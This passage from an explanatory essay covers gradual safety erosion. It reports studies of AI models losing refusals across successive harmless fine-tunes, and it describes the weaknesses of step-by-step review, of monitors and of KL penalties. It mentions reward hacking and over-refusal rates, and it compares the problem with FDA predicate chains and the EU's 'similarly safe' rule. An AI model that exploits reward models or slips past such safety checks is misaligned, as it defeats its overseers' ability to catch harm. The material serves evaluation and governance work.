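Older fishers have had more days to set a record, and people may exaggerate their best catches, so the factor of 25 probably overstates the decline. The finding about what young fishers believed is less open to that objection. Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, add that researchers need independent evidence of a real change before they can say anyone has forgotten it. They also distinguish generational amnesia, where young people never learn about the past, from personal amnesia, where people forget their own experience.

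Staff turnover would have a similar effect on the chatbot's reviewers. Someone who joins after the fifth update first sees the chatbot's score at 75. By the tenth update, this person has seen it fall 15 points, half the real total of 30. An AI model that reviews every update in a fresh session, with no record of earlier versions, sees even less of the decline, only the latest 3 points.

### Three causes that need different remedies

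Reviewers may not notice the change. Gino and Bazerman borrowed this idea from research on vision, in which people often miss gradual changes that happen in front of them. The remedy is to show the total loss since the start beside the loss from the latest update on the review form, so that nobody has to remember the original score.

Before the Challenger accident, engineers measured O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and kept records of it. Better displays would not have saved the shuttle, because the engineers saw the damage but had relaxed their standard to accommodate it. The remedy in such cases is to write the standard down before the first change and to record every exception as an exception. Outsiders can also help to judge the current state because they have not got used to it.

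Reviewers may also notice the change and consider it unacceptable, but approve it because refusing has become too difficult. An accountant who signed last year's doubtful accounts will find it awkward to reject this year's slightly worse ones, because the client can ask why last year's were approved. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, raised a similar objection on the night before the Challenger launch, when he complained that the engineers were proposing a new launch criterion at the last minute. People may also stick with a failing choice because they approved it earlier. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students picked a company division to fund. After it did badly, they gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice from someone else.

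A clearer display or a written standard is not enough for reviewers in this position, because they already know that the change is bad. Giving the decision to someone who did not sign the earlier approvals would help. A cumulative budget can also help, because updates stop automatically once it runs out and no single person has to stop them.

An auditor can often tell why a reviewer accepted a gradual change by showing them the first and latest versions side by side. Surprise suggests that the reviewer had not noticed the change. If the reviewer knew about it and defends the latest version, their standard has probably changed, though they may have learned something that justifies this. It is harder to detect when a reviewer stayed silent because they feared the consequences of objecting, since they may not be frank with an auditor either. Anonymous questions are more likely to reveal this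 fear.

The remedies can also work against each other. Regularly replacing reviewers brings in people who have no earlier approvals to defend, but they also take the current version as normal. A company that does this therefore needs to show each new reviewer the original chatbot as well as the current version.

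## Safety losses measured across successive fine-tunes

Two 2026 studies tested whether real models decline like the invented chatbot that loses 3 points with every update. Both fine-tuned openly available models several times in a row on harmless data and measured their safety after each round. With ordinary fine-tuning, every sequence in both studies left the model less safe than it was at the start.

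### Five fine-tunes in a row

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023, on medicine, law, computer code, finance and science in turn. In each round, they trained low-rank adapters on 5,000 examples. Their safety score, from 0 to 100, averages tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthfully it answers questions, and how free its answers are from social bias. They ran the sequence five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

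| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science | Largest loss in one round | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 | 17.9 | 66.5 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 8.8 | 37.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 2.7 | 9.8 |

Reviewers who allowed a safety loss of up to 20 points per round would have approved all five rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the model's safety score fell by 66.5 points in total, from 91.4 to 24.9. They would also have had good reason to approve the first three rounds, which raised the model's average score on medical, legal and coding tests from 38.2 to 62.7.

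A 20-point margin is generous. With a 15-point margin, the reviewers would have stopped at the law round, and with 10 points they would have rejected the first round. A strict margin can therefore catch the safety loss from ordinary fine-tuning on this model only by forbidding the fine-tuning. Other models often lose less in one round. In *SafeGene* (2026), a single fine-tune raised the attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9% on average across five model families, which a 10-point margin would allow.

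Developers can also satisfy a strict margin by using a training method that loses less safety each round, which slows the decline but also makes each round easier to approve. SafeGrad, an earlier method, removes the part of each training update that conflicts with safety. It passes every round under a 10-point margin but still loses 37.1 points in total. SafeAnchor, which Guo and colleagues propose, would pass even under the chatbot reviewers' 3-point margin, and it loses 9.8 points in total.

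With ordinary fine-tuning, the losses shrank to 10.9 and 7.8 points in the last two rounds. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the refusal rate nearing its floor, which left it less room to fall. Without that explanation, a reviewer might take the smaller losses as a sign that the model was stabilizing.

### How SafeAnchor works

SafeAnchor has three parts. The first finds out which changes to the adapters would affect safety most. It uses 500 examples, some pairing a harmful request with a refusal and others pairing a harmless request with a helpful answer. For each example it computes the gradient g, a list showing how a small change in each adapter number would alter the probability of the right answer. It then averages the products of these lists into a matrix:

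F = (1/500) Σ g gᵀ.

The safe answers are most sensitive to changes along the main eigenvectors of F. In a layer whose adapter has about 131,000 parameters, roughly eight of these directions accounted for 90% of the total sensitivity. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them after every round and merges the new ones with the old.

The second part keeps training away from those directions. If the columns of V are the safety directions and g is now the gradient from the medical or legal training, the method replaces it with

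g′ = g − V Vᵀ g.

If safety depended only on the first of three numbers, and the medical training would have changed them by 2, 5 and 1, SafeAnchor would change them by 0, 5 and 1. In layers that matter less for safety, it allows part of the change it would otherwise block, because blocking all of it made the model worse at its new tasks.

The third part is a monitor that sends the model 200 harmful requests after each round. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95% of the original model's rate, the method runs 200 extra training steps with safety examples mixed in. This happened three times in 15 rounds.

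Most of the benefit comes from keeping training away from the safety directions. After three rounds, the first two parts raised the safety score from 43.6 to 82.4. Adding a penalty, described below, raised it to 83.7, and adding the monitor raised it to 85.2. The protected model scored 61.4 on the medical, legal and coding tests, against 62.7 without protection. Results were similar on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where three ordinary rounds lowered the safety score from 88.7 to 39.2 and SafeAnchor kept it at 82.6.

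### Two reference points in one method

SafeAnchor also penalises training that changes the model's answers to the safety examples. The penalty and the monitor use different reference points. If p_t is the model's distribution of answers after round t, D measures how far two distributions differ, and s_t is the refusal rate, then

penalty = γ · D(p_{t−1}, p_t), while the monitor acts if s_t < 0.95 · s_0.

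The penalty compares the new model with the checkpoint saved after the previous round, so it works like step review. During the code round, it pulls the model towards the version that scored 87.1, not the original, which scored 91.4. The monitor always compares the model with the original.

The monitor should therefore have limited the total loss, but the published scores fell below the paper's threshold of 86.83, which is 95% of 91.4. The protected model averaged 85.2 after three rounds and 81.6 after five. After the code round, when the average first fell below the threshold, the monitor acted in only two of the five runs.

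One possible explanation is that the monitor counts only refusals, while the published score also includes truthfulness and bias. The model could have kept refusing harmful requests while the other two results got worse. The paper leaves this unclear because it defines the monitor's measure as a refusal rate but calculates the threshold from the combined score. Anyone copying the design should make sure the monitor measures everything the promise covers.

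*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single overall score would have missed the change because it affected only some of the traits tested.

Even with all its protections, the model lost about 2 points a round. At that rate, it would lose about 39 points over twenty rounds. Nobody has run the method that long, and Guo and colleagues warn that a longer sequence might eventually run out of directions that are safe to change.

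### Three tasks in every order

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the order of the fine-tuning rounds matters. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in all six possible orders. The tasks were completing Python code, summarising German news articles and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. After every round they sent the model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged the answers.

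| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B attack success rate (%) | Llama-3-8B attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 52.1 → 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 52.1 → 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1 → 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 52.1 → 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 5.8 → 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
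| Summaries, science, code | 52.1 → 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 5.8 → 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 52.1 → 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 5.8 → 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |

All twelve sequences ended with a higher attack success rate than the original model. On average, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Three rounds of code training alone, with a third as much data in total, raised the rate by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, so the increase didn't require switching between different kinds of task.

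In the second row, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last round. A reviewer comparing the new model with its predecessor would see a 15-point improvement and probably approve it. But the first two rounds had raised the rate by almost 21 points, so the new model was still 5.8 points worse than the original.

The science questions show a different weakness of step review. Training on them first raised Llama's rate only from 5.8% to 10.4%, so a reviewer might reasonably have classed them as low-risk. When they came last, the model ended at 47.7% on average. Most of that came from the earlier rounds, which had already raised the rate to 30.4%. But the science training also did more damage when it came last, adding 12.9 and 21.7 points in the two sequences that ended with it, compared with 4.6 when it came first.

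### The same score can hide different weaknesses

In both sequences, Llama complied with 30.4% of harmful requests after training on code and summaries, whichever came first. The same science training then raised the rate to 43.3% in one sequence and 52.1% in the other. Some of the gap could be chance, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran most orders only once. When they repeated the first order with three seeds, the final rate averaged 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

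*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a much larger difference between two Llama 3 8B models. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations left Llama 3 8B Instruct at 0.12 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The same fine-tuning raised the other model, which had just received a new kind of safety training, from 0.09 to 0.83. A reviewer who looked only at the scores before fine-tuning would have considered the second model slightly safer. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that tests of a model's present behaviour can't guarantee its safety after the next harmless update.

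Adding up separate measurements doesn't solve this. On the original Llama, the code, summary and science tasks raised the rate by 24.6, 22.9 and 4.6 points when each came first, a total of 52.1 points. The actual increases after all three tasks ranged from 13.8 to 46.2 points, so the sum overstated the damage in every order, as it did on Mistral. Unlike the two filters in the earlier example, these tasks interacted favourably, but a reviewer would have had to test the full sequence to know that.

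Guo and colleagues found little effect of order. They tried all six orders of medicine, law and code, and ordinary fine-tuning always ended with a score between 40.5 and 44.9. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results on Llama spanned more than 30 points. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, and nobody has tested which difference matters. The results may differ because German summaries, Python code and multiple-choice science have less in common than medicine, law and code. Guo and colleagues also averaged refusals with truthfulness and bias, which may have smoothed out some variation.

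Random variation makes small losses hard to judge in any of these experiments. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores shifted, often substantially, when the researchers changed only the random seed or the setting for how much the model varies its answers. Reviewers with a margin of 3 points may need to train and test several copies to tell whether an update stays within it.

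### Safety examples or the original model's outputs

Developers can reduce the losses by mixing a small set of safety material into every round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of using the same 500 examples, of which 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. One way trains the model on a written answer to each, refusing the harmful requests and helping with the others. The other trains it to match the original model's *logits*, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word. Both fit into one formula for the quantity that training tries to make small:

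L = task error + β · (error on the written answers) + α · (squared distance from the original logits).

Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives the first method, and swapping them gives the second. With both at 1, the model learns from both signals. The table shows averages over three of the six orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
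|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With written safety answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With matching to the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The written answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in a test that deliberately chooses ones resembling dangerous requests. Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals. On an easier test, Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. When the share of harmless examples was increased to half of the 500, Mistral trained with both signals refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer of the difficult harmless requests but answered 1 to 6 points more of the harmful ones.

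Matching kept both models close to their original behaviour, including their faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Unlike SafeAnchor's penalty, this method compares the model with the original in every round, so safety lost in earlier rounds doesn't lower the target. Matching the original, like matching any baseline, makes sense only if its behaviour is worth keeping.

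Ordinary fine-tuning also cut Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 72.4% to 11.1%. A company that had received complaints about refusals might approve the update for that reason. Testing only harmful requests would make the written answers look almost perfect, while testing only harmless ones would favour ordinary fine-tuning.

Tests of the tasks themselves would have revealed neither problem. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four training methods. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models: small harmless fine-tunes sharply raised attack success but left general ability largely intact. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), applying a quarter of a harmless update raised the unsafe rate in Korean, as judged by an automated safety filter, by about 4 points with no detectable fall in the task score. Random changes as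 large as the full update had no detectable effect on the Korean rate, so the size of a weight change is not a good guide to its danger.

### Why a look inside the model is not enough

Running hundreds of test requests after every update takes time, so developers might prefer to check something inside the model, such as its *refusal direction*. To find it, researchers feed the model harmful and harmless requests, record the activity in one of its layers, and subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In many models, erasing this direction from the activity removes most refusals. If fine-tuning left the direction unchanged, the model's safety might seem intact.

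Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the similarity between the direction in a fine-tuned model and the original is a poor proxy for safety. They scored similarity so that 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On Mistral, the model trained with the written answers scored 0.72 and answered 1.0% of harmful requests, while the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.74 and answered 69.6%. The model trained to match the original scored 0.98 and answered 46.7%.

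On Llama, erasing the direction removed 69% of refusals in the original model but only 6% after training with the written answers. Refusal apparently came to depend on something else, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked only one layer and can't say what.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, reached a similar conclusion with 20 models, most of them fine-tunes published by others. How closely a model's refusal direction matched the original's was only weakly related to how much the model had deteriorated across safety, hacking assistance, unnecessary refusals and general ability. One coding model kept almost the same direction as its original but scored 13.5 points lower on safety.

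SafeAnchor is open to a similar challenge because it assumes that safety depends on a few directions that training can avoid. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has a separate space of its own. Whichever view is right, blocking those directions did reduce the measured losses. But a company should still run the behavioural tests on a fine-tune that avoids those directions.

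### Newer models and longer sequences

Both studies used small, older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and a Mistral model), which date from 2023 and 2024 and have no more than 8 billion weights. The sequences were three to five rounds long, automated judges scored the answers, and the main tests used fixed requests, whereas an attacker would adapt them. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated their six orders on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the average rate rose only from 2.1% to 8.5%, so the direction of the effect seems more general than its size.

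Newer small models also lose safety over successive fine-tunes. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row. The attack success rate at the end was 16.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% when they trained only on examples that required moderate changes to the weights. The most damaging examples tended to be those with very short answers, such as classifications, because the safety-trained model would normally answer at length. This might help explain why science questions did so much damage at the end of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, but not why they did the least damage to Llama at the beginning.

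Bach and colleagues also describe safety as a basin with steep sides. Changes to the weights make little difference to behaviour inside the basin, but safety collapses beyond its edge. They make a fair argument for small steps, which is that many small updates might stay inside the basin where one large update would not. But they define drift as distance from the original model, and small steps in the same direction will eventually reach the edge.

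Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked safety within a single fine-tune of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples. They estimated the direction in which harmful training would move the weights, then measured movement along it. While the weights moved quickly from 0 to 6 on this measure, the model's safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. If a company spread the same training over several updates, the early ones might all look acceptable and give little warning of the drop in the last.

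Repairs after each loss may also become less effective. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternately damaged and repaired Llama 3.1 through five rounds of fine-tuning. Each repair worked well, but the unsafety left afterwards tended to rise gradually. The study deliberately used harmful data to do the damage, so the result may not carry over to ordinary updates.

There is less evidence on the largest models, and it is less direct, because outsiders can't fine-tune most of them repeatedly and can only compare successive releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive generations in four families of models that accept both pictures and text. Attack success rose by 8 points for GPT models and 10 for Claude models, but fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen, so later versions can be either safer or less safe. For GPT models, it rose by 18 points on requests with pictures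 and fell by 4 on text alone. A new generation can involve much more than another fine-tune, so these results don't show what a long series of fine-tunes would do to a large model.

### Merged models

Developers sometimes *merge* several fine-tuned models into one by blending their weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that merging several adapters may invalidate the assumptions behind each one's tests. The few available measurements are mixed.

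*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialised Llama-2 models in all ten pairs, and the merged models answered almost no harmful requests. The researchers did not try to get around refusals, so the result is weak evidence about subtler losses. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B each with the base model it was trained from. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the base model's share increased, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed fairly flat.

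In federated training, a related practice, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server repeatedly combines the results. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that small safety losses could build up over many rounds and that averaging could hide them. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a model of the problem, not a measurement.

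### Descendants on public model hubs

Han and Takahashi took published fine-tunes from Hugging Face and compared each with the official safety-trained version of its model. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. One of the eight was Meta's version from before the safety training, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2.

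Four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average safety loss, but all four refused more harmless requests than the original model. The safety score may also miss some changes, because a Llama version whose maker deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the official one. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models from about 2,700 derivatives, so their sample may not represent the rest.

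They compared every model with the original, which is the right way to measure the total loss but doesn't show how the loss developed from parent to child. No study described here measured safety at each generation of a public lineage, so it is unknown whether these lineages decline as steadily as the laboratory sequences did.

The shape of model family trees could make such a study easier. Laufer and colleagues traced the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found that the original had eighteen direct children, but all later generations descended from only two of them. Testing those two thoroughly would have checked an ancestor of every later-generation model, although it would not have caught safety losses introduced by later fine-tunes.

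A warning about a flawed model may not reach users of the models fine-tuned from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a model on Hugging Face whose file format could let an attacker run malicious code. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, and 82 small applications on the site used it. Security scanners had not examined most of the variants, and only the original carried the official warning. This was a software flaw rather than a loss of refusals, but a warning about unsafe behaviour would face the same obstacle.

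Developers may not know which model to use as the baseline. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, the standard document describing a model and its uses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes inferring a model's ancestry from its behaviour when records are missing or wrong. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training text, and the method relies on later descendants inheriting some of that increase. An auditor who identifies the ancestor this way can run the same safety tests on both models.

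## Comparing every state with a fixed baseline

An auditor who has both the original model and the latest one can test them side by side. Baseline anchoring makes that comparison a condition of every approval. Reviewers accept version t only if

S_t ≥ S_0 − m,

where S_0 is the baseline score and m is the margin. The step rule has S_{t−1} in place of S_0, so its guaranteed floor drops by m with every update. The anchored floor stays at S_0 − m however many updates there are. For the chatbot that started at 90, that is 87.

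A single 3-point loss uses up the whole allowance. Reviewers who find this too strict can combine two margins, for example 3 points for any single update to catch sudden drops, and 8 points in total to catch slow declines. The floor is then 82.

### Measuring change in all of a model's answers

A safety score covers only the behaviour its test measures. Developers can also measure how much a model's answers have changed in general. A language model gives each possible answer to a request a probability, and together these probabilities form its *output distribution* for that request.

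The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. An event can be any set of answers, such as all answers that comply with a harmful request. If one model complies 5% of the time and another 15%, the distance between them is at least 0.1. The maximum distance is 1, which occurs when the two models never give the same answer.

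The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is an average. For each answer from the new model P, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer is under P than under the old model Q, then average over P's answers:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old one is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit. It grows quickly when the new model often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. Developers like it because they can estimate it from a sample of answers.

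Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

total variation ≤ √(D/2).

If a step has a KL divergence of 0.02, the total variation is at most √0.01, or 0.1. The probability of any kind of answer can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points in that step.

In the worst case, total variation distances add up, so ten such steps could move the distribution by up to 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. That is the largest distance possible, so the bound rules nothing out. The sum slightly overstates the worst case, but the true worst case is still bad. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, and each update raises that rate as far as a KL divergence of 0.02 permits.

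| Update | Highest rate if each version stays within 0.02 of the previous one | Highest rate if each version stays within 0.02 of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | 53% | 10% |
| 8 | 72% | 10% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% |

Unlike a safety score, the anchored limit covers every kind of answer, including kinds that nobody thought to test.

But the calculation is for a single request, and developers usually average the divergence over many. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and the model changes only on those, an average of 0.02 allows a divergence of 2.0 on each. That is enough to raise compliance from 5% to about 82%. A developer who relies on this kind of limit should measure the divergence on harmful requests separately.

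### Fixed and moving references in training

AI developers already use a fixed reference in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model makes mistakes, and heavy training can end up exploiting them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how a model can come to produce nonsensical text that still earns a high reward. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues proposed keeping a copy of the initial model and penalising the new one for moving away from it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists a KL penalty of this kind as the most popular restraint in current use. If r is the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference, developers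 maximise the average of

r − β · D(π‖π_ref).

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from this reference. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for moving far, so developers who want a firm limit have to check the distance separately.

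The best model under this objective has a simple form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high-reward answers. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores complying with a harmful request 1 point higher than refusing it, and β is 0.5. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of complying by e², or about 7.4, so a compliance rate of 5% rises to 28%. If the reference is fixed, the rate stays at 28% however long training continues.

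If the developers make the trained model the new reference and train again, the odds grow by the same factor. The rate reaches 74% after the second round and 96% after the third. After k rounds, the result is proportional to π_0(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β), where π_0 is the first reference. Moving the reference k − 1 times therefore has the same effect as dividing the original penalty by k, even though the developers never changed β.

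Moving the reference can nonetheless work better in training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared periodic resets of the reference with a penalty that was weaker from the start and with one that weakened on a schedule. Resets performed better than either, even though the schedule and the resets lead to the same optimum in theory. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model was working well. Even when resets improve training, someone still has to compare the finished model with the first reference.

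A fixed penalty also does less than its popularity might suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that it worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the initial model, models did about equally well with or without the penalty, as judged by a second reward model standing in for real human preferences. This result may depend on the training settings. The experiments also used PPO, a common training algorithm with its own implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model. That implicit penalty works as a step rule. It made the distance from the initial model grow much more slowly but set no limit on it.

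### Medical devices with 95 ancestors

American regulation of medical devices allows long chains of comparisons without a fixed baseline. Under section 510(k) of the federal law, a company can bring many devices to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective (FDA, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, 2023). The predicate may date from before the law took effect in 1976, or it may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

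*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain back from DePuy's ASR XL, a hip replacement in which metal moves against metal. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades through 95 devices, 52 of them versions of the hip socket. In September 2008, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat operations. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

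Congress had meant high-risk devices like this one to go through premarket approval, in which the FDA judges a device on its own evidence. In 1990, Congress told the agency to schedule the change. Ardaugh and colleagues found that 19 types of high-risk device could still use the equivalence route at the end of 2012.

The lineage doesn't prove that each of the 95 devices was slightly worse than the one before. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* traces metal-on-metal hips back to the 1930s. A metal-on-plastic design from the late 1950s largely replaced the early metal-on-metal hips because fewer of its patients needed an early repeat operation. The ASR XL's trouble may have come mainly from the return to metal, or from its own design, rather than from many small losses. But the lineage does explain how the device reached patients without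 anyone testing it on them first, because every comparison could rest on an earlier one. The registry for England and Wales instead compared the device's results with those of hip replacements in general.

Long lineages are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, over an average of seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These figures are underestimates because some records are missing. Chains are also forming among AI devices. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 137 of the 141 main predicates for AI devices cleared through the equivalence route in 2024 had been cleared through that route themselves.

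Flaws can also pass down a chain of devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that its maker had recalled. Relying on a recalled predicate is legal unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

The FDA's *510(k) Memorandum #K97-1* tells manufacturers that change their own devices to compare each new version with the one the agency most recently cleared, not with the one just before it, and to count the incremental changes together. Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices* describes the same approach in the agency's 2017 guidance. Ten small changes can therefore trigger a new review together even if none would have done so alone. However, the baseline is fixed only until the next clearance,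 when the newly cleared device replaces it.

### Proposals to repair the chain

Redberg, as reported by UCSF (2013), proposed taking high-risk devices out of the chain altogether. They would need premarket approval and also randomised clinical trials, which premarket approval doesn't always include. The trials would test safety directly, but few people would accept their cost for every minor change to a low-risk device.

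The FDA has put more effort into the choice of predicate. In 2018 it considered publishing the names of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push manufacturers towards newer ones. It reasoned that new devices should match modern technology, and newer predicates would have moved the baseline forward faster. After public comments, the agency accepted that age was a poor guide, because an old implant may have decades of evidence behind it, while newer software may have better protection against hackers.

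The FDA's 2023 draft guidance instead recommends that manufacturers prefer predicates that were tested with well-established methods, perform at least as well as expected, have no unresolved safety problems in their design or use, and have had no design-related recall. These criteria are sensible, but they are only recommendations, and the draft would not change the legal test of equivalence. A manufacturer could follow all four and still compare its device with the latest in a long chain of predicates. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the document as "under construction". The agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

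### The EU's "similarly safe" models

European AI rules contain a similar shortcut with a more firmly fixed baseline. AI companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and their "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A company can do less work on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

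To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenarios. It must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of relevant capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, such as in its safeguards, that would foreseeably make it riskier. If the model qualifies, the company can skip having independent outside evaluators test it. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updated report that its most capable models otherwise need every six months.

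Whether this permits chains depends on which models can be references. A model qualifies if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or if the company has completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. In both cases, the company must also know enough about the model, and no one may have good grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

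Suppose model A has had a full assessment and model B qualified as similarly safe to A. On the most natural reading of the Code, model C can't then qualify by comparison with B. The Code describes similarly safe models as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, so B hasn't completed it and can't be a reference. The company would have to compare C with A, which is baseline anchoring, and any small increases from A to B would count again.

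However, the Code does not explicitly state this prohibition. A company might argue that B completed the process in the reduced form that the rules permit, and that the AI Office has its report. To rule out this argument, the Code would need only one more sentence, stating that no model may serve as a reference for a risk if it relied on similarly safe status for that risk itself.

The older models are a weaker point because, like medical devices from before 1976, they can become references without ever having had the full assessment. This gap should matter less with time, because a much more capable new model can't match their low capability scores. It could matter more for a new model that is no more capable than an old one but refuses fewer harmful requests. The quick tests measure capability, and successive fine-tunes can make a model less safe without lowering its task scores. Only the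 requirement of no *known* difference could then exclude the new model, and a company that hasn't looked for weaker refusals may not know of any.

The Code handles a failed baseline better than American medical device law, which lets a recalled device remain a valid predicate indefinitely. Under the Code, if a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the steps the dependent model skipped.

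The reference rule doesn't apply to most routine updates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes EU guidelines under which all later development from one large initial training run counts as the same model. For such updates, the company must revise its safety report when something materially undermines the report's case that the risks are acceptable. Because the comparison is with the report, several small changes made since the report should count together.

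### Where a fixed baseline fails

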